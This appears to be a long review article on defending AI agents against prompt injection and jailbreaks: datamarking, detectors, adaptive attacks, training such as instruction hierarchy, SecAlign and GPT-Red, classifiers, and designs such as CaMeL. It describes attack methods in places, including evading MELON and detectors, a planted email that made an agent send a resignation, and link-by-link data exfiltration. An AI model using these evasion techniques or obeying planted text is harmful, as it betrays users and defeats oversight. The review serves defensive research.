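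Hines and colleagues identified these weaknesses themselves and suggested remedies, such as having the application choose a new random marker for each request. If the marker has five symbols, each chosen from 30, an attacker has one chance in 24.3 million of guessing it. They recommended Base64 for encoding, but only with the most capable models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first.

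An attacker may not need to guess the marker. The model has to understand an email to summarise it, so it can still read any instruction inside. Writing style can also override a correct role tag. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, there is a possible model that treats the marked text exactly as another model treats the original. Marking therefore protects an application only if the application's model treats the marked text as data rather than instructions.

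*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, also raises doubts about why spotlighting succeeded in early tests. It describes a defense that inserted a marker into incoming email every eight characters and worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If the same is true of datamarking, the low success rates of attacks against it may partly reflect the familiar wording of the 1,000 test attacks.

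Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. Hackers imitated the tones to make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do this with current language models.

### Repeating the user's request

In prompt sandwiching, the application repeats the user's task in a message after each tool response. The mail assistant then reads the request for a summary after a stranger's email, just before it acts. This can help when planted text distracts the model from its task.

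Repeating the user's request helps less when the planted text is presented as part of the task. Suppose an attacker writes in an email that the assistant must forward the latest invoice before it can open the remaining messages. Repeating the request for a summary may then make the model more likely to forward the invoice, because doing so appears necessary to complete the summary.

### Detectors and base rates

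A detector is a separate program or model that reads and scores each document before the main model reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the application drops the document or stops the task.

The text alone may not show whether a document is an attack. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless from the user but malicious in a document. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, add that whether text is an attack depends on what its sender has the authority to decide. A supplier may set the amount of its own bill, but an unrelated sender may not change it. Planted text can also make a false claim instead of giving an instruction, such as that the finance team has already approved a payment. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that current defences largely miss such claims, though it cites a test in which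 false claims in code comments failed to sway eight models reviewing the code.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more clean documents than injections. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's assistants read a million documents a day and one in 10,000 contains an injection. A detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would catch 90 injections a day and flag about 10,000 clean documents.

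| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and ten injections still get through every day. If the company raised the threshold, and this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and detection to 70%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and 30 missed injections a day. False alarms also add up within a task. At a rate of 1% per document, reading 20 clean documents has an 18% chance of setting off at least one.

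Chen and colleagues' data suggest that a deployed detector had a similar problem. Over roughly a year, the classifier protecting a browsing agent flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues combined these with pages that matched certain keywords, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on whether each remaining page contained an injection. The models confirmed injections on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged contained a confirmed injection.

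### Detectors on the text that agents read

Developers often choose a detector by its benchmark score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether such scores predict how 15 detectors perform inside an agent. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. No attacker was involved, so any alarm on the tool outputs was false. Liu then planted known attacks in the same outputs and also used BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

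The table's first two columns use each detector's standard threshold. The other three show how many injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to give 1% false alarms.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
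| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It was among the worst on AgentDojo, and it gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Its training data also included most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. Training on these texts didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't.

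The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched this training data and found none of the benchmarks' attacks in it. An application developer can therefore do much better by choosing a detector trained on the kind of text the application's agent reads. Liu used only fixed attacks, so these detection rates are upper bounds.

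A high overall score can also hide false alarms on particular subjects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. No threshold on any of the three detectors they trained gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on these prompts to 10% or less. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so ordinary users would see fewer, but a security team's mail might closely resemble these prompts.

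Leading language models used as detectors still trade missed injections against false alarms. On web pages in HTML, Chen and colleagues' results imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections and flagged 14.3% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught roughly 80% and flagged 4.0%. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the researchers trained for the purpose, caught 98% and flagged 1.35%, at about 18 cents per thousand pages. When the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%. Its training and test pages also came from the same collection, as PIGuard's did for BIPIA, so it may do worse on other pages.

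### Attacks adapted to the defence

The best-known test of these measures against attackers who adapt is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had done similar work in image recognition in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they broke 13 published defences against images altered to fool a classifier.

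Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences. Nine work without retraining the main model:

- Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. RPO's added text is meant to block jailbreaks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON infers that the document caused it.

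The other three defences train the model to resist. Developers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the 12.

The researchers attacked these defences by proposing texts, scoring the results and revising the best ones. On AgentDojo, a language model did the revising, with up to 800 tries for each of 80 scenarios. For detectors, it also received the detector's confidence score. For some other defences, the researchers trained the attacking model on its successes and failures. In the contest described earlier, more than 500 people also attacked some of the defences.

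The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the automated search. All but the last column are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median tries to first success | Search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
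| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test with that attack alone could not have measured how well the defences worked. RPO failed in 98% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

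The successful attacks exploited how each defence works. The search's prompts against sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step required by the user's. Its prompts against detectors resembled office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file whenever they reschedule a meeting. Its prompts against MELON contained instructions that applied only if the agent wasn't summarising, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

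Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defences add no robustness is too strong for that model. Repeated searches might narrow that gap, since individual runs varied a lot. PIGuard stopped more attacks on Gemini than any other defence in the table, but it also cut the number of user tasks the agent completed by about half.

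### Whether partial filters are still worth having

A filter that attackers can beat may still make them work harder. David C accepts that marking outside text can make injection more difficult. He adds that attackers usually have to refine their text, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack. Nasr and colleagues say detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these defences against an attacker limited to 12 rounds of revision. They planted attacks in three existing benchmarks: AppWorld, where an agent works across everyday apps; VitaBench, which covers customer service; and Terminal-Bench, where the agent works in a command line. The agent and the attacker both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each cell gives the results for AppWorld, VitaBench and Terminal-Bench, in that order.

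| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Task score without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0%, 45.9%, 44.4% | 82.5%, 96.0%, 82.2% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8%, 24.7%, 22.2% | 73.6%, 88.8%, 68.9% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0%, 20.0%, 37.8% | 80.4%, 92.6%, 77.8% |
| MELON | 35.4%, 25.9%, 26.7% | 65.1%, 88.5%, 66.7% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7%, 43.5%, 28.9% | 77.1%, 92.5%, 73.3% |

Sandwiching roughly halved the number of successful attacks, and so did spotlighting on two of the three benchmarks. Spotlighting lowered the agent's ordinary scores by only two to four percentage points. MELON lowered them by up to 17 points and used about 70% more tokens, because it runs the agent twice. None of the benchmarks had more than 87 attacks, so small differences between defences are unreliable. But the low-overhead measures clearly helped against an attacker with few tries.

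Filters and markers hinder an attacker much less when the attacker can keep trying. In Nasr's test on Gemini, the median number of tries before a success rose from 13 with no defence to 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate how many extra tries the defences require. Still, an automated attacker can easily make 46 tries.

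Results from the human contest were mixed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate per attempt from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one attempt in nine to one in 250. On another task, contestants succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each comparison used a single task, and contestants could put more effort into one version than the other.

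A company's logs record an attacker's extra attempts only if the attacker makes them on its live assistant rather than on a private copy with the same model and a downloaded detector. The operator must also separate the real alarms from the false ones, and in the invented example only 90 of more than 10,000 alarms are real.

Detection rates can also mislead about how many users a filter protects. A detector that catches 90% of distinct injections will usually treat identical emails alike, so if an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people, the detector will tend to flag nearly all the copies or almost none. This favours an attacker who has tested the email beforehand. But an operator who discovers the attack in one mailbox can search all the others for the same text and remove the copies that assistants haven't yet read.

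## Tests of models trained to resist, and of classifiers run by providers

A company that develops a model can train it to ignore planted instructions and can run its own classifiers on what users send and what the model writes. Someone building an application on the model can't do either. Companies have used training mainly against prompt injection and classifiers mainly against jailbreaks.

### Teaching a model to rank instructions

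In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models are easy to hijack because they often give untrusted text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over web pages and other tool output.

A model that ignored everything below the top rank would be useless, so the training included two kinds of example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher one. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed them at different ranks, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model learned to answer as if it had never received the lower-ranked one. The mail assistant, for example, should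 write the same summary it would write if nobody had planted anything in the mail.

For tasks such as translation, the researchers collected answers from a model given an extra warning not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded answers where the injection had still worked, then removed the warning and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the rest. When a user message told the trained model to output a certain phrase, the model translated that instruction into Spanish.

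Wallace and colleagues compared this model with one trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved by 63% against attacks that extract the developer's instructions, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. The main drawback was that the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and harmless questions about its instructions.

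These tests didn't include an attacker who revised the text after each failure, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Ranking instructions also helps only if the model correctly identifies each passage's rank, and writing style can override the role tags that mark that rank.

Their training treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. This works when a user asks for a summary, but not when the user asks the model to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. OpenAI's later *Model Spec* covers the second case by letting a user delegate authority to such text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a finer ranking with five levels, and a training method that penalises more serious violations more heavily.

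### Showing the model the wrong answer too

StruQ, an earlier defence, trained models only on the correct answer to a prompt containing an injection. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this is not enough. Unlike a two-label classifier, a language model has a vast number of possible replies, so making the correct one more likely may leave one that obeys the injection almost as likely as before.

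SecAlign therefore trains on three texts at a time. The first is a prompt x with an injection in it, such as a request for a program that recognises prime numbers, followed by a stray question about dinosaurs. The second is the desired answer y₁ (the program), and the third is the undesired answer y₂ (a reply about dinosaurs). A common way to train on such pairs, direct preference optimisation, minimises

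−log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]),

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, β is a chosen constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the program and halves that of the dinosaur reply, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to about 0.22.

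Chen and colleagues trained five models on two simple kinds of injection and tested them on others. Handwritten attacks never succeeded. Attacks optimised by a program with full access to the model succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, at most a quarter of the rate for StruQ. These results were good for 2024, but each test gave the model only a single instruction with some data attached, and no tools to misuse.

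*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapted the method for agents with two changes. It places the injection at a random position in the data and uses the starting model's own replies as both the desired and undesired answers. Both changes are meant to stop the model from learning things unrelated to security, such as a new writing style. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

### Training an attacker along with the defender

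A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those. To address this, OpenAI has trained a second model to attack the first. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this method for an agent that operates a web browser. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act if it read that text. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before submitting a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't see the agent's reasoning.

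One of its attacks planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the successor, which trains an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red may write, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a success. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender can't do well just by stopping work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

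OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios unlike those in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many tries either side had, so the results don't show which was better per attempt. But they do show that a contest can miss most of the scenarios where an attack is possible, since people had found a working attack in fewer than a sixth as many scenarios as GPT-Red.

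GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation, where it could observe the agent's tool calls, and used only the finished version on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in scenarios held back from training. The success rate of attacks with forged reasoning fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

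OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for attacks by GPT-Red, which finished its own training before it helped to train GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against the finished model might do better. The figure also covers only direct injections. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In the replayed Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic reported, all of them indirect, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20% chance of failing within 15 tries. If those tries were independent, that would be about 1.5% per try, or 30 times OpenAI's figure.

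OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The GPT-Red results don't contradict this, since even a 0.05% failure rate lets some attacks through. OpenAI's more modest aim in the Atlas post was to keep making attacks harder, and a lower failure rate does that because attackers need more attempts.

Some outside experts doubted that this is enough. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune that automated attacks can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). In his view, agents lack a clear boundary around what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. He raised this objection before GPT-Red, and the later results address only part of it, because a lower failure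 rate doesn't limit the damage when the model does fail.

### When a larger collection of attacks doesn't help

Training against an automated attacker works only as well as the attacks the attacker finds. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each one against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model copies recorded actions from runs without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and is rewarded for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

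PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer's succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three worked, and its last column is for the researchers' own attack program, PIPETTE-Red.

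| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four setups, but only the first row shows a difference of more than two cases. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those rows are a poor test of the effect of size. The results are better evidence that thousands of extra attacks can fail to help than that they do harm. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates come from a stress test and don't estimate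 everyday risk.

He and colleagues suspected that both programs had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. For example, a program might find that claiming the user's task is already finished helps, and then make that claim in every email it writes. Both programs had a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters.

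To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced thousands of these descriptions to a short list of strategies. A second model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds, which indicates that later injections added no new strategies.

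PIPETTE-Red uses the same score as part of its reward. Each injection earns a bonus of

success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't, and E is how fully the known strategies explain it. A working injection with E = 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. With this bonus, the score on unfamiliar attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. The models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were also the most resistant in all four setups. Its collections were the largest as well, so variety may not deserve all the credit, but their size rules out the idea that large collections are bad in themselves.

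Training models to resist injections often made them worse at ordinary tasks. With no attacker present, Llama completed 40% of AgentDojo's user tasks before training and only about 16% after supervised training on either of the older collections. Reinforcement learning did less damage but still gave the model little to learn from, because a model that ignored the injection and then gave up on the user's task scored zero, the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

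The full PIPETTE method therefore scores each token the model writes by comparing its probability if the model had been told to ignore the planted text with its probability if told to follow it. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the score is log 4, and training makes the token more likely. The method also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the last tool output contained an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. After this training, Llama completed 41% of the user tasks, about the same as before.

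He and colleagues also ran two searches, TAP and GENETIC, that revised their text over up to about 250 tries per case. The table shows how many of the 40 cases each search succeeded in. SecOPD, another trained defence, teaches a model to act as it would without the planted text.

| Model | Defence | TAP | GENETIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
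| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy | 20 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE added | 2 | 4 |

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to follow the instruction hierarchy, but GENETIC still succeeded against it in 37 of the 40 cases. Meta-SecAlign's seemingly strong results were only two cases better in each column than the undefended Llama's. Llama was probably hard to hijack partly because it was bad at using tools.

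PIPETTE did best throughout, but a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. A stronger attacking model succeeded in far more scenarios in Google DeepMind's tests, and would probably do better against PIPETTE too.

### Classifiers around the model

To defend against jailbreaks, a provider can also leave the model unchanged and check the text going in and coming out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are harmful or permitted, and uses it to generate many artificial examples. It trains two classifiers on these examples, along with many harmless requests and replies to reduce false alarms. If new threats appear, it can change the constitution and generate new examples.

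The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. This is useful against role-play, which disguises the request, because the answer still has to contain the forbidden material. The input classifier screens for attempts to get around the output classifier. Neither classifier can stop a request split into parts if the answer to each part is harmless.

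The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. The first is a check that uses little compute and covers everything. The second, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, uses more compute and examines only what the first flags as suspicious. The system increases total compute by 3.5%. Professional attackers found about one serious weakness per 198,000 queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

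The system refused 0.05% of real users' queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless queries blocked is lower. Biologists and others whose ordinary work resembles misuse are probably refused more often than the average user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless uses.

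Anthropic reduces false alarms partly by selling one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model for organisations that apply for access to do legitimate work in those fields. This helps the people most likely to trigger false alarms, but it means Anthropic has to judge each customer instead of each request.

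OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers and later checks for misuse. Its *Path to Astra* describes activation classifiers, which examine a model's internal numbers much as linear probes do, and safeguards that take account of earlier conversations. These safeguards could help against requests split across conversations if the attacker keeps using one account. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

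### How long experts need to break the safeguards

If every safeguard can fail, the time it takes to break one is more informative than whether anyone has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures that time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

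How much protection the increase gives depends on how long the older model took to break. If it took ten minutes, the newer one would take less than seven hours, which would stop a casual user but not a determined expert. That time also includes finding a method, so anyone who gets a finished method from someone else can skip the search until the provider blocks that method. AISI found the increase only for certain models and kinds of request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that protection still varies between companies. A provider may use its best classifiers for biology and rely on the model's own refusals for other subjects.

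People also disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from elsewhere and the rest contained only general information already public. As in the laboratory tests, whether general information counts as a success depends on how the tester scores answers. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses severity levels and reports that testers found no jailbreak of critical severity.

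### What the companies' own figures count

The figures below come from AI companies' system cards and related company documents of 2026.

| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections that succeeded, per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreak requests the model refused | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser scenarios in which an injection succeeded | 0% of 129 |
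| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections that succeeded on the first try, in an agent operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 tries | 78.6% |

A single success rate can't summarize the results for Opus 4.6, because they varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February system card that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a screen, safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the total would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others.

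The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a bold conclusion from the 0% result. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Anthropic also chose the scenarios itself, and an attacker would look for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

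The jailbreak figure for GPT-6 Astra is a refusal rate, so a higher number is better, unlike in the other figures. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the same requests, so the share not refused fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. These figures cover only the model's refusals. A classifier may still block a request that the model fails to refuse, and the answer may be of no use to the person asking.

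Google has published fewer comparable results. According to VentureBeat, its Gemini 3 model card described improvements over earlier models without giving attack success rates. Google DeepMind's researchers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios, but this was a research test with harmless goals and Google's other defences switched off.

Readers therefore can't use these numbers to rank the three companies, because a company that builds a better attacker reports a worse result for the same model. To compare the models, testers would have to run the same attackers against all of them, with the same goals and number of tries, and with safeguards either on for every model or off for every model.

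## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Filters and training make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but neither eliminates the risk. Developers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and write the surrounding software to block harmful actions. For example, if that software never sends attachments to unknown addresses, no email can make a mail assistant forward an invoice to a stranger, however persuasive it is.

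*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three, because it can open the invoice, read mail from strangers, and send messages. Removing any one of these features prevents the theft.

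Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a limit. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: handling untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an email that tells the assistant to delete the user's mail.

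Meta tries the rule on an email bot much like the mail assistant. Each way of satisfying it has a price:

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user gives up | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of all other mail | A trusted sender forwards planted text, or loses control of their account |
| Private data | It runs in a test mailbox with nothing sensitive in it | Almost everything the assistant is for | It sends spam |
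| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers | The summary is false or leaves out a message |

Removing the third property requires controlling which web addresses the application loads, as well as controlling mail. If a deceived agent puts data in an image's address, the attacker's server receives that data as soon as the application displays the image, even if the user never clicks on it.

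Even so, Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three features to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests and which it began offering to ChatGPT users in June 2026. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk, because it removes some functions.

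Anthropic restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages to exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages the tool had already opened. This prevented Claude from adding private data to an address and visiting it. Ayush Paul, a security researcher, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer this way. The software had enforced its rule correctly, but each choice among 26 links can transmit almost five bits of information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

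### Two models, one of which never reads the mail

A useful mail assistant needs all three features of the trifecta, even though combining them is dangerous. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing them between two models. The privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two.

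Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1, and tells the model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
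5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller does so.

Even if the quarantined model follows an instruction in the email to forward an invoice, it cannot send anything because it has no mail tool. It can still write a misleading summary, including one that persuades the user to copy private data into a website. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only after checking that the answer is on a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".

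### CaMeL, step by step

The two-model pattern is vulnerable when a value from untrusted text becomes part of an action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness and proposes a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

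Suppose the user writes, "Send the latest invoice to my accountant, whose address is in the last email." From this request alone, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", mail)
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line and labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Here `mail` is labeled as coming from an outside sender, and `address` inherits that label because the quarantined model found it in `mail`. The label on `invoice` might list the user and the accountant as permitted readers.

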